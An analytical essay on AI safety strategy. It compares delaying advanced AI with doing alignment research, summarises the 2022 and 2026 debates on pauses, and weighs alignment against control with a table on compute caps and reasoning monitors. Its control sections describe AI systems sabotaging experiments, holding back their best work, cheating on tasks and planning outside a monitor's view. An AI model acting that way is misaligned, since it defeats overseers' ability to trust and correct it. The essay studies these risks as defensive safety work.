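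Gan's formulas also allow a direct comparison. A company that starts with the usual 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research can cut capability research to 15% throughout the takeoff period, delaying its end by 7.4 months. It can instead raise safety research to 40%, or do both.

| Policy | Left for customers | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
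| Neither | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| Less capability research | 80% | 58% | 77% |
| More safety research | 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Both | 45% | 16% | 71% |

In the table, an eightfold increase in safety computing beats the delay, but that is too large a change to show that research is better in general. A smaller increase, to 14.8%, only matches the delay. The two work well together when research is productive. When research is weak, the delay alone raises the risk, and combining it with extra research brings no further benefit.

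The comparison also depends on how much customers are willing to give up. Under Gan's 11.5% limit on their losses, the best policy that also slows capability research leaves the risk less than one percentage point lower than the best policy that doesn't, because delay quickly uses up the losses allowed.

### The 2022 debate

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez compared buying time and direct safety research as career choices. In a field of 300 equally productive researchers, one who spends a year buying time instead of doing research makes up for the lost work by delaying advanced AI by a three-hundredth of a year, or about 29 hours.

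Researchers aren't equally productive, though. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. If ten of the 300 each do 50 times as much as any of the others, a typical researcher breaks even with a delay of 11 hours, while one of the ten needs a delay of 23 days. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised people with promising approaches to stay in research.

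Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, suggested talking to capability researchers, demonstrating deception in existing models, finding flaws in the alignment methods that companies planned to rely on, and holding events for researchers from different organizations. Several of these are also safety research, so people don't always have to choose between buying time and doing safety research.

Critics argued that if about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on capability, a person would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching from research. This arithmetic is right if buying time means persuading capability researchers to stop one at a time. Getting one of 30,000 equally productive people to stop for a year delays AI by about 18 minutes, which gives 300 safety researchers less than four days of extra work in total.

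One reply was that the number of capability researchers cancels out because it makes both kinds of work harder. That seems wrong for individual persuasion, because a bigger industry is harder to slow. But a rule can slow all 30,000 capability researchers at once. Suppose a rule delays dangerous AI by four months, roughly the forecasters' estimate for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Three hundred safety researchers would then gain 100 person-years. Ten people who campaign for a year instead of doing research would, on average, gain as much research time as they give up if they raise the chance of the rule by 10 percentage points. A recent rough estimate puts the technical safety field at up to 1,500 people, which would lower the required increase to as little as 2 points.

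The imbalance is also the best argument for direct research. By one estimate, companies invest over $600 billion a year in AI, while spending on AI safety is below $0.2 billion. Doubling safety spending would be cheap, and the same money would hardly slow AI development if it were spent competing with these companies. Doubling the budget wouldn't double research output, because money can't immediately produce good researchers, but the argument holds even if output grows by less.

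Other critics thought clumsy attempts to buy time would backfire. *Ways to buy time* quotes a warning from Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, that people doing outreach had distorted alignment arguments to fit the conventions of machine learning papers. Some readers came away thinking the goal was to teach AI systems moral philosophy, or that companies had already solved the problem. A safety researcher at an AI company had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment and thought only two had succeeded. He expected large-scale outreach to do more harm than good and thought the better ideas on the list were jobs for the companies' own safety teams.

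Larsen thought the strongest objection to buying time was that cautious companies might slow down and lose to careless ones. Success requires someone to find a solution and the company building the most advanced AI to use it. If a delay raises the chance of finding a solution from 30% to 40% but lowers the chance that the company uses it from 80% to 60%, the chance of success stays at 24%. Larsen and colleagues accepted this trade-off because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution.

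Grace objected that people working on technical alignment treated its enormous difficulty as a reason for enormous effort, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. The signatures on the 2026 open letter support Grace to some extent, but they don't show that outreach persuaded anyone. The behavior of recent models may have done more than outreach to persuade people.

### The 2026 debates

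The time left before superintelligence now looks much shorter. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median arrival date at perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown. Short timelines make each month of delay more valuable, since an extra month adds 8.3% to a one-year window but only 1.7% to a five-year window. They also leave less time to secure a delay. Jurkovic thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months, and that they should instead press AI companies or the California government for aggressive pacing or a pause. He would turn to the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

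Jurkovic recommends that many technical people outside the AI companies do work that makes a pause possible, such as measuring how companies use their computing power and investigating incidents. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers, in case nobody manages to slow development.

Some ways of seeking a pause could weaken safety research. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers Plan A, a global pause that would hopefully last decades, but wants to keep Plan C ready in case the race continues. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead of the others and use their lead to do alignment research at the last possible moment, with help from AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander opposes telling cautious companies to stop unilaterally and their employees to quit, because if the race continued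 anyway, no careful company would be in the lead and the leading companies would have fewer alignment researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that most of the disputed actions help both plans. For instance, better-informed politicians can support a treaty, or demand more safety work if there isn't one. He thinks quitting loudly might also help Plan A without clearly harming Plan C. Whether quitting helps probably depends on the job, since losing a capability researcher slows the race a little, while some safety research is lost when an alignment researcher leaves.

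Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that avoids much of this conflict, in which a company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. If a company with 100 safety researchers moved another 200 people into safety work, a six-month pause would produce as much safety research as about ten months at the old rate, even if output grew only with the square root of the number of people. Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to commit to a conditional pause, in which each stops only if its rivals do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

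Grace (2026) thinks in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping AI too little is far more dangerous than stopping it too much, and that many people therefore worry too much about getting regulation exactly right. The argument is strong if the danger is large and researchers use the time well. If safety research is weak, as in the last column of the table above, extra time can be dangerous unless the stop comes early.

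In late November, Herd and cousin_it (2026) published a debate on the general question, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged drafts privately and revised them until both were satisfied, and their positions "converged a lot". cousin_it argued for activism to slow the race. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary whose details may be unreliable, cousin_it cited Ralph Nader, who helped make cars safer without working on car technology. Also according to the summary, Herd thought the answer depended on the project, and both ended up recommending work on alignment and on slowing AI down.

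According to the summary, alignment work can also do harm if it removes visible misbehavior without fixing the underlying problem, because people then see fewer warning signs and become less cautious. Suppose a 12-month window has a 50% chance of growing by another 12 months after an alarming incident, so that its expected length is 18 months. A technique that hides the warning and cuts this chance to 45% has to make research 3.4% faster to break even. But withholding good alignment work so that AI systems misbehave more visibly would be a dangerous gamble, and Barlark reports a comparison with playing chicken with the headlights off. It would be better to publish what the original model did before anyone corrected it.

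### Alignment or control?

Safety researchers have a similar dispute over whether to make AI systems trustworthy or to control them if they aren't. The same multiplication applies. If there is a 30% chance that a system is misaligned and a 50% chance that control then fails, the chance of disaster is 15%. Reducing either factor by a tenth, to 27% or 45%, lowers the chance of disaster to 13.5%, so the choice depends on which reduction is easier to achieve.

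Critics of control think it is crucial only for a narrow range of systems, those that could take over without it but can't with it. Those systems are very capable, and each improvement in control has to hold against an even more capable system that is looking for weaknesses. Alignment researchers work with training methods and data, which don't resist them, so the critics expect alignment methods to keep working on more capable systems. They also worry that a contained but misaligned system will do poor research, and that treating AI systems as enemies could encourage them to act like enemies.

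Supporters of control reply that it becomes useful much earlier, because a system too weak to take over can still sabotage experiments, hold back its best work or steer alignment research in the wrong direction. Catching such a system helps researchers align its successors. Control also makes imperfectly aligned systems more useful. If a model cheats on 10% of difficult tasks and monitoring brings that down to 2%, researchers can rely on far more of its work. Progress in control is also easier to measure, because researchers can attack their own safeguards in the setting where they will use them. A scheming AI might still try something they haven't thought of. Companies already have commercial reasons to work on alignment, so outsiders may add more by working on control.

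The length of the window matters less if the company uses it badly. Suppose control lets a company use AI labor equal to ten times today's safety workforce for five months. That could provide 50 months' worth of safety research at today's rate. If the company gives safety only a tenth of the labor, it gets five months' worth, and if half of that work is useless, it gets two and a half. Doubling safety's share of the labor would help as much as doubling the length of the window, and a company could do it in a day. So control researchers have a strong interest in how companies allocate AI labor.

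By one rough estimate, 20–25% of technical safety researchers work on alignment and 5–6% on control, a ratio of about four to one. The critic who made the estimate would prefer eight alignment researchers for each control researcher, while others in the same discussion suggested between two and four. These are all personal judgments, but none of these people wants to abandon either field, and several would accept a ratio near the present one.

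### Five questions for comparing measures

For most decisions, asking the same specific questions about each measure is more useful than asking "time or research", which is too broad. The table applies these questions to a 15% compute cap and to a monitor that reads the written reasoning of a company's AI researchers.

| Question | Compute cap | Monitoring of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How much net delay does it cause? | About a year by Larsen and Dean's estimate, or 7.4 months in Gan's scenario | None, unless it leads developers to avoid faster but less readable designs |
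| How likely is it to last? | Depends on politics, enforcement and rivals | Depends on how much models can plan without writing it down |
| What research happens meanwhile? | Depends on whether safety research gets the freed chips | Depends on whether the AI researchers do safety work |
| What does it cost? | Better models arrive later, audits take effort, and some safety research that also improves capability has to stop | Computing power, reviewers' time and false alarms |
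| How does it affect other safeguards? | They last longer if capability is what defeats them, but a sudden end to the cap could let the company catch up quickly | It provides evidence for safety cases, but an unnoticed failure weakens every safeguard that relies on it |

The cap scores well on delay and the monitor on making AI labor usable, so a planner who considered only one of these questions would always pick the same safeguard. The last question can change the ranking. Suppose there are 12 months for safety research, and in the last six, AI researchers could double its pace but are too dangerous to use without a monitor. The monitor alone raises useful research time from 12 months to 18. A cap that makes every stage last twice as long raises it to 24 on its own. Using both raises it to 36, a gain of 24 months, compared with 18 if their separate gains were simply added.

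If each measure independently has a 50% chance of working and otherwise adds nothing, the expected gain is 3 months for the monitor, 6 for the cap and 10.5 for both. But if the monitor fails unnoticed, the cap makes the harm worse, because the company then relies on untrustworthy AI researchers for 12 months instead of 6. So the case for combining the two depends on catching such a failure early.
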